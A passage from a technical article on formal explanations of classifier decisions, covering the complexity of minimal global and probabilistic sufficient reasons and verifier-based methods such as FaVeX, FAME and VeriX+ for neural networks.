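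The second row of the table depends on a model having only one minimal global reason, whereas a single decision can have 2 × 10^29 minimal local reasons. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that the minimal global reason is unique by showing that the features shared by two global reasons are themselves a global reason. For a more direct proof, let R be the set of features that matter somewhere, meaning that changing the feature alone changes the decision for at least one input.

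1. Every global reason contains all of R. If it left out a feature in R, there would be two inputs that differed only in that feature and received different decisions, although they agreed on every feature in the reason.
2. R is itself a global reason. Take two inputs that agree on R, and turn one into the other by changing one feature at a time. Each change is to a feature outside R, so the decision never changes.

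So R is the only minimal global reason, and it is also the smallest. The greedy algorithm finds it whatever order it uses.

This makes the search much simpler, because we can check each feature separately instead of comparing sets of features. To prove that a network has no global reason with k or fewer features, it is enough to give k + 1 pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair receive different decisions and differ in only one feature, which is a different feature for each pair. These pairs can be checked quickly, so the problem is in coNP. The search can use a verifier, a program that either proves a property of a network for every input in a region or finds a counterexample. It needs one run per feature, whereas all known methods for finding a smallest local reason need exponentially many runs in the worst case.

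Linear models, by contrast, are harder to explain globally than for a single input. We know how many points each feature contributes for one applicant, but a global explanation depends on which totals are possible across all applicants. Suppose a lender awards whole numbers of points for various criteria, plus half a point for a long-standing address, and approves anyone with at least T + ¼ points. The address matters only to an applicant whose other points add up to exactly T. Checking whether such an applicant is possible is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan, Amir and Katz use this construction to prove that global reasons for linear models are hard both to check and to find.

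Step 2 of the uniqueness proof uses inputs that may never occur, and without them the result can fail. Suppose a form asks for both age and year of birth, and the model approves anyone over 30 according to the age box. Over all possible forms, age is the only minimal global reason. Over forms filled in correctly on a given day, year of birth would also settle the decision in almost every case, and if the form asked for the full date of birth, there would be two minimal global reasons, age and date of birth.

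### Why the global reason says so little

For the loan rule, the minimal global reason is all five criteria. Each criterion affects the decision for some applicant who meets exactly three, so none can be left out. A reader learns from this explanation that the lender uses its five criteria, but not that it requires three of them.

The same is likely to happen with larger models. A pixel must be included in the global reason if just one pair of images differs only in that pixel and is classified differently, even if both images look like static. This is why Bassan, Huang and Katz complain that such explanations often list nearly all the features. A global reason also lists features without their values, so it cannot be used to tell which decision an input will get.

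The features that the minimal global reason leaves out can be more informative than those it includes. If it leaves out race, changing a person's race never changes the decision, whatever the other features are. An auditor enforcing a ban on using race needs to know this, although it doesn't rule out discrimination through a feature correlated with race, such as a postcode.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, use the term "global abductive explanation" differently, to mean a set of feature values that forces a particular decision, such as "meets criteria one, two and three, so approve". The loan rule has ten minimal explanations of this kind for approval and ten for refusal. They are more informative than the list of all five criteria, but each covers only some applicants.

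### Does the worst case matter in practice?

These hardness results describe the worst case, so a particular bank's model may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the properties of a model that determine how hard it is to explain in practice.

Parameterized complexity does this by measuring running time in terms of both the overall size n and a second number k, such as the number of trees in a model. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most g(k) × n^c steps, where g is any computable function and the power c does not depend on k. For example, if n is 1,000 and k is 10, then 2^k × n is about a million steps, while n^k is 10^30.

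Two NP-complete problems illustrate the difference. One is to place at most k guards at the junctions of a museum so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. Solving this takes about 2^k × n steps, so it is manageable for a few guards even in a huge museum. The other is to find k people in a town who all know each other. Complexity theorists believe this problem has no fixed-parameter tractable method.

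Ordyniak and colleagues apply this analysis to decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and ensembles (collections of models that decide by majority vote). Some restrictions make finding a smallest sufficient reason tractable, but others that seem just as helpful do not.

| Model | Restriction | Is a smallest sufficient reason tractable to find? |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | The reason has at most k features | Only for very small k, since the time grows roughly as n^k |
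| Ensemble of trees | Few trees, each of them small | Yes |
| Ensemble of trees | Small trees, but any number of them | No |
| One list of rules | Few rules | Yes |
| One list of rules | Short rules, but any number of them | No |

For one tree with 100 features, trying every set of three takes 161,700 checks, but trying every set of ten takes about 17 trillion. A lender can therefore find out whether a very short reason exists, despite the NP-completeness result.

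The result for rules is more surprising, because people usually consider if-then rules readable. If a three-feature rule led to approval, those three features are a sufficient reason. But checking whether fewer features would suffice may require checking whether the other rules cover every remaining case, which is the problem of telling whether a formula is always true. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that even a minimal reason is hard to find for a long list of short rules.

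*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) similarly finds that ensembles with few trees are tractable to explain, while ensembles with many trees are not, even if each tree has a fixed size. We can check a reason by going through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, but 100 such trees have 10^200. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of trees alone, so some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable if the trees can be large.

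*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* also shows that explaining an ensemble of even a small, fixed number of linear models is intractable. For example, one model can require at least T points and another at most T, so an applicant satisfies both only with exactly T points. Deciding whether any applicant can score exactly T is again the subset-sum problem.

However, that problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. If a scorecard's points are whole numbers that add up to at most 1,000, there are at most 1,001 possible totals, and a computer can list the totals that occur by adding one criterion at a time. It can then quickly check whether a feature ever changes the decision. So the coNP-completeness of global reasons for linear models is not an obstacle for an ordinary scorecard.

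These results help much less with neural networks. Ordyniak and colleagues prove a general theorem for circuits built from "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates: finding smallest reasons is fixed-parameter tractable if the circuit has a fixed number of majority gates and a low rank-width. Low rank-width roughly means that the circuit's wiring can be split up like a tree, with only simple connections between the parts. But each unit in a neural network adds up weighted inputs, much as a majority gate does, and a network may have thousands or millions of units.

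Limiting a network's depth does not make it easy to explain either. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. They also find that finding a smallest contrastive reason is hard for networks with six layers and strictly harder for networks with 36, under a standard type of assumption in parameterized complexity and with limits on the precision of the weights.

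No known restriction that ordinary networks satisfy makes the problem easy, so the objection that hardness results describe only the worst case has to rest on measurements. Bassan, Eliav and Gur say that their limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods, but that many of those methods scale badly or rely on strong assumptions. Settling for a minimal reason avoids searching through sets of features, but an image with 784 pixels still needs 784 checks, and each can be slow for a large network, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out.

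## Computing proven explanations for real neural networks

Each check in the deletion algorithm runs a verifier once to determine whether the decision stays the same throughout a region. When pixels can be any shade of grey, a region contains infinitely many inputs, so verifiers calculate with ranges of values instead of single values.

### Bounding and splitting

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* demonstrates the calculation on a network small enough to check by hand. The network has three input features, each between 0 and 1, three hidden ReLUs, and a score for each of two classes. It predicts the class with the higher score. For the input (0, 1, 1), the scores are 15 and 46, so it predicts class 2.

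To check whether features 2 and 3 are a sufficient reason, we hold both at 1 and let feature 1 take any value from 0 to 1:

1. The first hidden unit computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, which now lies between 3 and 5. The second unit also lies between 3 and 5, and the third between 6 and 7.
2. The score for class 1 is twice the first unit plus the other two, so it lies between 15 and 22.
3. The score for class 2 is the first unit, plus the second, plus five times the third, plus 10. It lies between 46 and 55.

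The lowest possible score for class 2 is above the highest possible score for class 1, so features 2 and 3 settle the decision.

This method can produce ranges that are too wide to show which class wins. If no feature is fixed, the ranges are 0 to 22 for class 1 and 10 to 55 for class 2, which overlap. But the two scores depend on the same inputs, so class 1 cannot score 22 while class 2 scores 10. It is better to bound the difference between the scores. Class 2's score minus class 1's is 10 plus four times the third unit, minus the first unit. The first unit is never above 5 and the third is never below 0, so class 2 always leads by at least 5. The network therefore chooses class 2 for every input, and the empty set is a sufficient reason. The worked example in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* compares the separate ranges and ends with feature 3 as the reason. A reason that is minimal when checked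 with one verifier may therefore not be minimal when checked with a better one.

Practical verifiers use tighter bounds, but these still widen over many layers. When they are too wide, the verifier splits the problem, as De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) describe in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The verifier picks a ReLU that could be either active or inactive in the region and treats the two cases separately. For example, suppose the score is ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, with x between −1 and 1. The ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1, so the bounds run from −0.5 to 2.5 and leave the sign uncertain. But if x is at least 0, the ReLU equals x and the score is exactly 0.5. If x is negative, the ReLU is 0 and the score is above 0.5. This proves that the score is positive for every x in the range.

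Each case may need splitting again, and N uncertain ReLUs can produce 2^N cases. Verifiers therefore have a time limit, which De Palma and colleagues set at one or five minutes per run. The verifier also searches for a counterexample during the run, so a run can end with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

### A narrower promise

The sufficient reasons defined earlier hold whatever values the other features take. For neural networks, most of these tools prove something weaker, which is that the decision stays the same as long as every other feature stays within a small distance ε of its original value. This distance is called the radius. Formally, S is a sufficient reason at radius ε if

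f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z whose features are all within ε of those of x.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of objects). The radius is 0.01 for the first two and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. Image files usually store brightness in 255 steps. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 lets each free pixel change by up to two steps, while 0.001 is about a quarter of one step. A proof for a CIFAR-10 photograph would then cover infinitely many inputs, but the original photograph would be the only one that an ordinary image file could store.

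A reason now guarantees only that small changes to the pixels outside it cannot alter the decision; turning one of those pixels from black to white still might. The guarantee doesn't cover a smudge, a shadow across a road sign, or the same digit drawn one pixel further left. If no small change to the whole image can alter the decision, the empty set is a sufficient reason, so the most stable decisions get no explanation.

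On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average size of a reason from 59 pixels to 219. A larger radius gives a stronger guarantee, but each run of the verifier becomes harder and fewer pixels can be left free.

### One pixel at a time or in batches

The deletion algorithm's answer depends on the order in which it tries the features, so researchers start with the least important ones. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the average MNIST reason had 153 pixels when the algorithm started with the pixels to which the network's output was least sensitive, and 231 when it went through the image in order.

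VeriX+, a 2024 tool that later work uses as its benchmark, also saves time by testing pixels in batches. It lets half of the remaining pixels vary at once. If the verifier proves that the decision stays the same, VeriX+ frees all of them after a single run. If not, it halves the batch and tries again.

The verifier has to check each batch as a whole because, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*, two features may each be safe to free alone but not together. For instance, if the lender requires any three of its five criteria, an applicant who meets four would still get the loan after losing any one of them, but not after losing two.

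Batches are less useful when the reason is large, because most of them fail. On the largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested, an MNIST explanation took 9,165 seconds with repeated halving and 7,980 seconds when testing pixels one at a time. Their algorithm, FaVeX, starts with batches and switches to single pixels once the verifier fails on a batch of one. It also reuses the splits and near-counterexamples from earlier runs, since consecutive runs often differ by only one pixel.

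### Shrinking the network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up each run by merging hidden units that behave similarly. In the three-feature network, with features 2 and 3 fixed, all three hidden units lie between 3 and 7. Replacing them with a single unit with this range gives scores of 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2. These ranges are wider than before but still don't overlap. Because they contain every score the original network could produce, any reason sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

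If a proof fails on the merged network, it may still succeed on the original. With only feature 3 fixed, the merged network gives overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. The algorithm then tests a counterexample from the merged network on the original. If the original's decision changes too, the feature has to stay in the reason. Otherwise the algorithm undoes some of the merging. Here, merging only the first two units gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so the proof succeeds. This approach is called abstraction refinement.

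The experiment used 100 images and compared the method with running the verifier on the full network throughout. It also tested Anchors, a popular method that samples inputs to look for sufficient features.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image, full network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time per image, merging units first | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time per image, Anchors | 0.56 s | 1.17 s | 0.14 s |
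| Anchors explanations that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |

Merging cut the time by 41%, 36% and 56%, but explaining the classification of a traffic sign still took nearly three hours. The traffic-sign network has only about 600,000 weights and classifies 84.8% of signs correctly.

Anchors is thousands of times faster on traffic signs, but most of its explanations failed the test even at these tiny radii. It is designed only to find explanations that give a high probability of the same decision on the inputs it samples, so these failures are consistent with its design. But anyone who reads its output as "these pixels guarantee the decision" will usually be wrong. The proven reasons also looked more sensible, with an average of 93% of their pixels inside the part of the image that human annotators had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors.

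The method can also explain a numerical output by requiring the output to stay within a set tolerance. One test used a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on the aircraft's wing. An explanation took 36 seconds to compute and contained 699 pixels on average. An earlier paper reported 8,815 seconds for the same architecture.

### When the verifier runs out of time

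An inconclusive run doesn't show whether a feature matters, so the usual response is to keep the feature in the reason. This is safe because fixing more features never breaks the guarantee. On large networks, however, the resulting reason can consist entirely of features that nobody has shown to matter.

De Palma and colleagues found this on a network with 17.2 million weights and about 230,000 ReLUs. With one minute per run, the usual method took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image. It kept 452 pixels for MNIST and 731 for CIFAR-10, and found no counterexample for any of them.

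Their alternative sorts pixels into three groups. The verifier has proved that the pixels in the first group can vary together without changing the model's decision. It has found a counterexample for the second group, and the third is undecided. When FaVeX tests a new pixel, it lets the undecided pixels vary as well, which makes counterexamples much easier to find. The explanation consists of the second and third groups, and the proof still holds when all of those pixels are fixed.

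The average MNIST explanation on this network contained 457 of the 784 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were undecided, and took about 74 minutes to compute. The average CIFAR-10 explanation contained 733 of 1,024 pixels and took 109 minutes. These averages come from only three images per dataset. The radii, 0.25 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10, were much larger than in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The network came from earlier research, where it was trained specifically to be easy to verify, which can reduce accuracy.

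Even a counterexample does not prove that a pixel is needed, because the counterexample may also depend on changes to undecided pixels. De Palma and colleagues show this with a nine-feature model trained on breast cancer data. The usual method keeps the undecided feature 7 fixed and proves that feature 8 can vary safely. FaVeX lets feature 7 vary too, finds a counterexample, and so puts feature 8 in the explanation.

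The time needed grows steeply with the size of the network, although the radius also differs between these MNIST experiments:

| ReLUs in the network | Radius | Images | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 s |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 613 s |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 4,447 s |

The ReLU counts in the last two rows are for colour images, and the versions for digits may have somewhat fewer.

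### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, can use each bound to free several pixels at once. It calculates the most that each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead, and frees pixels as long as their combined effect cannot eliminate that lead. Suppose the lead is 10 points and three pixels could reduce it by at most 2, 3 and 7 points. The first two can vary together, but all three together could reduce the lead by 12 points. With several rival classes, each has its own limit, and finding the largest set of pixels that stays within every limit is NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule instead, which came within nine pixels of the best answer on average in a single round.

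The bounds are tighter when fewer pixels can vary. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a limited number of pixels change at once, frees the pixels it can, and recalculates the bounds.

On a small traffic-sign network with a few thousand weights, FAME took 7.4 seconds on average and returned 322 pixels, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and returned 338. But FAME's bounds cannot prove that every returned pixel is needed. Running VeriX+ afterwards to establish this brought the total time to 138 seconds, so most of the speed advantage came from skipping that check. On another traffic-sign network, FAME was again faster but returned 333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+. These averages exclude images whose classification was already stable at the chosen radius.

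Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a common design in which some connections skip layers. The network has just over 100,000 weights, and exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory on it. A single round of FAME freed about five of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes. The complete procedure ends with a step that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is lower, at 241. The averages may cover different images, but the paper does not explain the drop.

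### Do hundreds of pixels explain a decision?

People can take in an explanation of 457 pixels at a glance if it is shown as a picture and the pixels form a recognisable shape, but a numbered list of those pixels is useless to them. In one traffic-sign example from *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the edges of the sign are enough to determine the decision, without its interior. De Palma and colleagues consider one of their own explanations too large to be meaningful under the usual method, but find that the pixels with counterexamples show how one digit could turn into another.

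Such a picture can show where a decision is vulnerable to small changes. It gives almost no information about other images, because the guarantee applies only to images that match hundreds of pixels exactly and are close to the original everywhere else. Two photographs of the same road sign taken a second apart would not meet that condition. If the input were a table of 457 financial or medical measurements, the explanation would not form a recognisable shape.

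An explanation can cover more inputs if it doesn't fix features individually. For the original loan rule, "meets the first three criteria" covers four possible applicants, while "meets at least three criteria" covers all 16 who would be approved. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) compute such explanations as formulas that can relate features to each other. A general-purpose logic solver proves that every input satisfying the formula gets the same decision. To make this manageable for deeper networks, they hold some hidden units in the active or inactive state they have for the original input, which can make the formula cover fewer inputs. They report that their explanations are more general than VeriX's and much faster to compute, but acknowledge that the formulas are still large and complex, so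 people need separate tools to visualise them.

### Networks designed to be explained

Another option is to change the network. A neural additive model is a type of generalised additive model that uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results. The method for points systems can therefore find a smallest reason once a verifier has bounded each feature's effect. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of verifier runs needed to find a smallest reason from exponential to logarithmic, and each run involves only one of the small networks.

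These models cannot represent interactions, such as debt mattering only when income is low. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows small groups of features to share a network, and proves that finding a smallest reason then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if the groups have a fixed maximum size. The problem is hard because one feature can belong to several groups. Suppose a feature belongs to two groups, whose scores are −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the decision does not change. But taking the worst case for each group separately gives −4, which is impossible because the feature cannot be 0 and 1 at once.

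Refaeli and colleagues accept this pessimism and look for the smallest reason that would hold even if each group could choose its own value for a shared feature. Any such reason is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, though it may be larger than necessary. They can also find a true smallest reason if the groups overlap only a little. Across nine benchmarks, their explanations were significantly smaller than those from standard algorithms, and the models were much more accurate than ordinary additive models.

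A more radical approach trains a network to output its own reason. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues add a second output that scores each feature from 0 to 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the network processes each image twice. On the second pass, an attack algorithm tries to change the decision by adjusting the other pixels within a radius of 0.12, while the chosen pixels stay fixed. Training penalises wrong classifications, decisions that change under attack, and long reasons.

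The reasons are short and can be computed almost instantly. On MNIST, the average reason had 1.4% of the pixels, or about 11, and the decision survived attack in 99.3% of cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average reason had 0.46% of the pixels, the decision survived in 80.9% of cases, and accuracy fell by 4.7%.

However, surviving an attack does not prove an explanation correct, because the attack may miss a counterexample. Anchors scored 97.5% on MNIST in this test, compared with 25% in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, even though its radius was 12 times larger. The two studies used different networks, so the type of test may not account for the whole difference. The high scores are also weak evidence that the chosen pixels matter, because any 11 pixels would pass if the network's decision would survive the attack with no pixels fixed.

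Bassan and colleagues also applied their method to BERT, a 2018 language model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. The reasons contained 29% of the text on average, and the decision stayed the same in 98% of cases when blank tokens replaced the rest. These are the much weaker kind of reason, which covers only one fixed replacement for the other features.

### The distance to today's language models

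De Palma and colleagues call even their largest networks small compared with those in many real applications, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* says that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. A language model with seven billion weights, small by current standards, is about 400 times the size of the 17-million-weight network. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, explaining one word of its output would take about a month. It would probably take longer, because the number of cases can grow exponentially and nobody trains ordinary language models to be easy to verify.

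It is also harder to define a small change to text, because a word cannot change by 1% as brightness can. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* includes one small language benchmark, on medical safety, and instead varies the numbers that represent a whole sentence inside the model. An explanation took 0.7 seconds to compute and contained about seven features on average. Because these features are numbers in the model's internal representation, a reader cannot learn from the explanation which words determined the decision.

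## Reasons that hold with high probability

An exact sufficient reason allows no exceptions, so it tends to be long for high-dimensional inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with images. Changing a small patch of a photograph can often change a network's decision, regardless of the size of the recognised object. An exact reason has to rule out every such change, so it covers much of the image. The paper therefore proposes allowing rare exceptions.

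Requiring a reason to hold only with high probability can make it much shorter. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 51 of 101 criteria. For an applicant who meets them all, an exact reason has to fix 51 criteria. If a coin toss decides each criterion outside the reason, and approval only has to be 99% likely, fixing about 21 is enough. With 10,001 criteria and a threshold of 5,001, an exact reason has to fix 5,001, while one that holds with 99% probability has to fix only about 230.

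### The definition, and the loan rule again

Let x be the input to explain, S a set of features and δ a probability, such as 0.99. Draw a random input z from some distribution, keeping only draws that agree with x on S. Then S is a probabilistic sufficient reason at level δ if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ.

In a hypothetical example from *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026), an exact reason that guarantees an applicant's approval might have to list six conditions, including citizenship, time in employment and the age of the account. An income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30% might be enough for approval for 98% of the applicants who meet both conditions.

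In the original loan rule, the applicant (1,1,1,0,0) meets three of the five criteria, which is just enough. If each free criterion is equally likely to be met or missed, the probability of approval depends on how many of each kind the reason fixes:

| Met criteria fixed | No unmet criteria fixed | One unmet criterion fixed | Two unmet criteria fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
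| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two of the met criteria form a reason at level 0.85, while an exact reason needs all three.

### Adding a feature can weaken a reason

Fixing one met criterion raises the probability of approval from 0.50 to 0.69, but fixing one unmet criterion lowers it to 0.31. Fixing more features cannot weaken an exact reason, because the features already fixed guarantee the decision. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. If the network classifies it as "cat", fixing the pixels that show the cat makes that classification likely, and also fixing the pixels that show the dog makes it less likely.

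This breaks the deletion algorithm, which starts with every feature and removes those that aren't needed. Suppose we want a reason at level 0.7 for (1,1,1,0,0), and the algorithm tries the criteria in order. Removing the first leaves two met and two unmet criteria fixed, which gives a probability of only 0.50, so the algorithm keeps the first criterion. It keeps the second and third for the same reason, then removes both unmet criteria. One pass returns three criteria, although any two of them would give 0.88.

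Repeated passes would correct this mistake, but they do not always work. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three binary features. The model outputs yes for every input except the three with exactly two 1s. For the input (1,1,1), the probability of a yes is 1 with all three features fixed, 0.5 with any two or any one fixed, and 0.625 with none fixed. At level 0.625, the algorithm cannot remove any single feature, so it returns all three, even though the empty set also meets that level.

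Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal probabilistic reason for every decision tree, unless P = NP. By contrast, one pass of deletion is enough to find a minimal exact reason for a tree. They also prove that repeated deletion works for monotone models, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no, as long as the model's yes answers can be counted quickly. The loan rule is monotone, so a lender using it would only need to repeat the passes until no more features can be removed.

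For other models, one option is to accept a "locally minimal" set, from which no single feature can be removed, although removing several at once might work. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that such sets are useful in practice for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of probabilistic model. In the three-feature example, however, the full set is locally minimal.

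### Checking a set is cheap, but finding the smallest is not

To check whether a given set is a reason, we can draw random values for the free features, run the model and count how often the decision stays the same. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples needed to estimate the probability to within ε with confidence 1 − α:

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 at 99% confidence, the formula gives about 1,060 samples, and for an error of 0.01, about 26,500. These counts don't depend on the number of features or the size of the model. At the 0.05 error level, sampling needs about a thousand runs of the model for a check that might take a verifier hours.

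Calculating the probability exactly is still intractable. Wäldchen and colleagues note that the difficulty comes from borderline cases, since no reasonable number of samples can distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.98999999, a difference few users would care about.

The number of candidate sets is a much bigger obstacle, since 784 features give 2^784 possible sets. Only about 110,000 samples per set would be enough to make the estimates for all of them accurate to within 0.05 at once, with 99% confidence.

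Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. The class PP contains questions about whether more than half of all possibilities pass a quick test. NP^PP contains search problems in which checking each candidate requires answering such a question. The result holds for any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, and for neural networks as well as logical circuits. Allowing exceptions makes reasons shorter but does not make the worst case any easier, because NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ, the class for smallest exact reasons.

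Accepting a reason that is somewhat too long does not help much either. The proof turns the choice of features into the choice of a solution to a logic puzzle:

1. Take a logical formula with 100 variables. Deciding whether any assignment makes it true is NP-complete.
2. Replace each variable with 14 yes/no features, and treat the variable as true only if all 14 are 1. The input to explain has 1 for every feature.
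3. Fixing all 14 features makes the variable true. Leaving them random makes it false, except with probability 1 in 16,384. Choosing which groups to fix therefore amounts to choosing an assignment.
4. Add a million further features, and let the model also answer yes if all of those are 1.

If some assignment makes the formula true, there is a 99% reason with at most 1,400 features. If none does, every 99% reason must fix all one million additional features. An algorithm that reliably found a reason close to the smallest size could therefore determine whether such an assignment exists. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for d features and any α above zero. Returning all d features guarantees a factor of d.

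*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves a similar result even for trees. It is NP-hard to distinguish a tree and input with a very small, very good reason from a tree and input for which even mediocre reasons include almost every feature. However, Arenas and colleagues found that general-purpose logic solvers could handle practical instances, so it may still be possible to find short reasons for many ordinary trees.

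### Averaging over every input

Finding reasons becomes easier if we average over inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues define a global probabilistic reason as a set of features S for which

average over x of P( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ,

where x and z come from the same distribution. They prove that this average never falls when we add a feature. In the loan rule, with all 32 applicants equally likely, it rises from 0.50 with no criteria fixed to 0.57, 0.64, 0.72, 0.81 and finally 1.

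The average can rise even when the probability falls for a particular applicant. Of the 16 possible applicants who miss the fourth criterion, 11 are refused and five are approved. Fixing that criterion lowers the probability of the same decision from 0.50 to 0.31 for the approved applicants but raises it from 0.50 to 0.69 for the refused ones.

The general proof compares pairs. Take a group of inputs that agree on S, and let p be the share that the model approves. Two random members of the group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Now add a yes/no feature, which splits the group into shares P₁ and P₀ with approval rates g₁ and g₀. The probability that two members of the same subgroup get the same decision is higher by

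2 P₁ P₀ (g₁ − g₀)²,

which is never negative. For the first criterion in the loan rule, the two shares are ½ and the approval rates are 11/16 and 5/16, so the increase is 0.07.

Because the average never falls when we add features, deletion works again: if no single feature can go, no group of features can go either. Bassan and colleagues combine this with results about local reasons to show a sharp contrast:

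| Task | For one input | Averaged over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reason for a decision tree, independent features | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP | Polynomial time |
| Minimal reason for a neural network, fixed dataset | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP | Polynomial time |
| Nearly smallest reason for a neural network, fixed dataset | No bounded approximation in polynomial time unless P = NP | Within a constant factor, if the features are also independent |

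There can be many minimal global reasons, however. An exact global reason must include all five of the lender's criteria, but at level 0.7 any three are enough, so there are ten minimal reasons.

The results for neural networks depend heavily on the fixed dataset. To compute the average, we run the model once on each row, group the rows that agree on S, and count how often two rows in the same group get the same decision. In high dimensions, the groups quickly shrink to one row each as S grows. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows of independent, evenly split yes/no features. Any 20 features divide the input space into about a million cells, so almost every row is alone in its cell and is compared only with itself. Those 20 features then score almost 1, whatever the model does.

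Koriche and Bounia avoid this by running the model on new inputs, which they generate by drawing each feature independently. Their method splits the model's decisions into separate contributions from single features, pairs, triples and so on, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The global measure for a set S is then

½ × (1 + the sum of the squared contributions that involve only features in S).

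In the loan rule, each criterion contributes a square of 0.14, which gives 0.57 for one criterion and 0.64 for two.

Koriche and Bounia's method can find combinations that a greedy search misses. In one test, the model answers yes whenever a decoy feature is 1. When the decoy is 0, the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among several other features is odd or even. Knowing some of those features is useless without the rest, so a search that adds one feature at a time picks the decoy and then sees no improvement. The greedy search ended with an error of 0.25 in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed at least three features. Their method found the full set in all 40 of its runs.

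Such traps seem to matter less in real data. Koriche and Bounia trained small networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features and looked for the best set of one to five features. Their method found it in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211, but the greedy result was never more than 0.018 worse than the best. With five features allowed, their method took 4 to 41 minutes on the datasets whose times appear in the main results, while the greedy search took less than a second. With about 60 features, their method needs several hours and no longer guarantees anything, and it is far from being able to handle images.

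### What the average hides

In the loan rule, fixing four criteria gives an average probability of 0.81, but each applicant's probability is either 0.50 or 1. It is 0.50 when the applicant meets exactly two of the four, because the outcome then depends on the fifth. This happens in six of the 16 combinations, and in the other ten the four criteria determine the decision. A refused applicant who reads "these four criteria explain 81% of decisions" cannot tell which group they are in.

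A high average may also give little information about the features. If a model refuses 95% of applicants, two random applicants get the same decision 90.5% of the time. The empty set of features is therefore a global reason at level 0.9. But for each approved applicant, the probability that a random applicant gets the same decision is only 0.05.

Reporting the distribution of local probabilities alongside the average would expose both problems. This takes little computation with sampling, because the set S is already known and only needs checking.

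### Testing popular explanations by sampling

Sampling can also test explanations from methods that offer no guarantees. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use methods that score each feature, and keep the quarter of features with the highest scores. They blank out the rest of the input and record the network's decision. Then they restore up to r of the hidden features, chosen at random, to their original values. The stability rate is the probability that the decision stays the same. They call this "soft stability", whereas hard stability requires the same decision for every choice of up to r hidden features.

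In one example, a network classifies a photograph of a loggerhead turtle. The patches chosen by LIME, a popular scoring method, are enough for the network to recognise the turtle, but restoring three more patches changes its answer to "coral reef". Hard stability shows only that this explanation can fail when three patches are restored, while the stability rate also measures how common such failures are.

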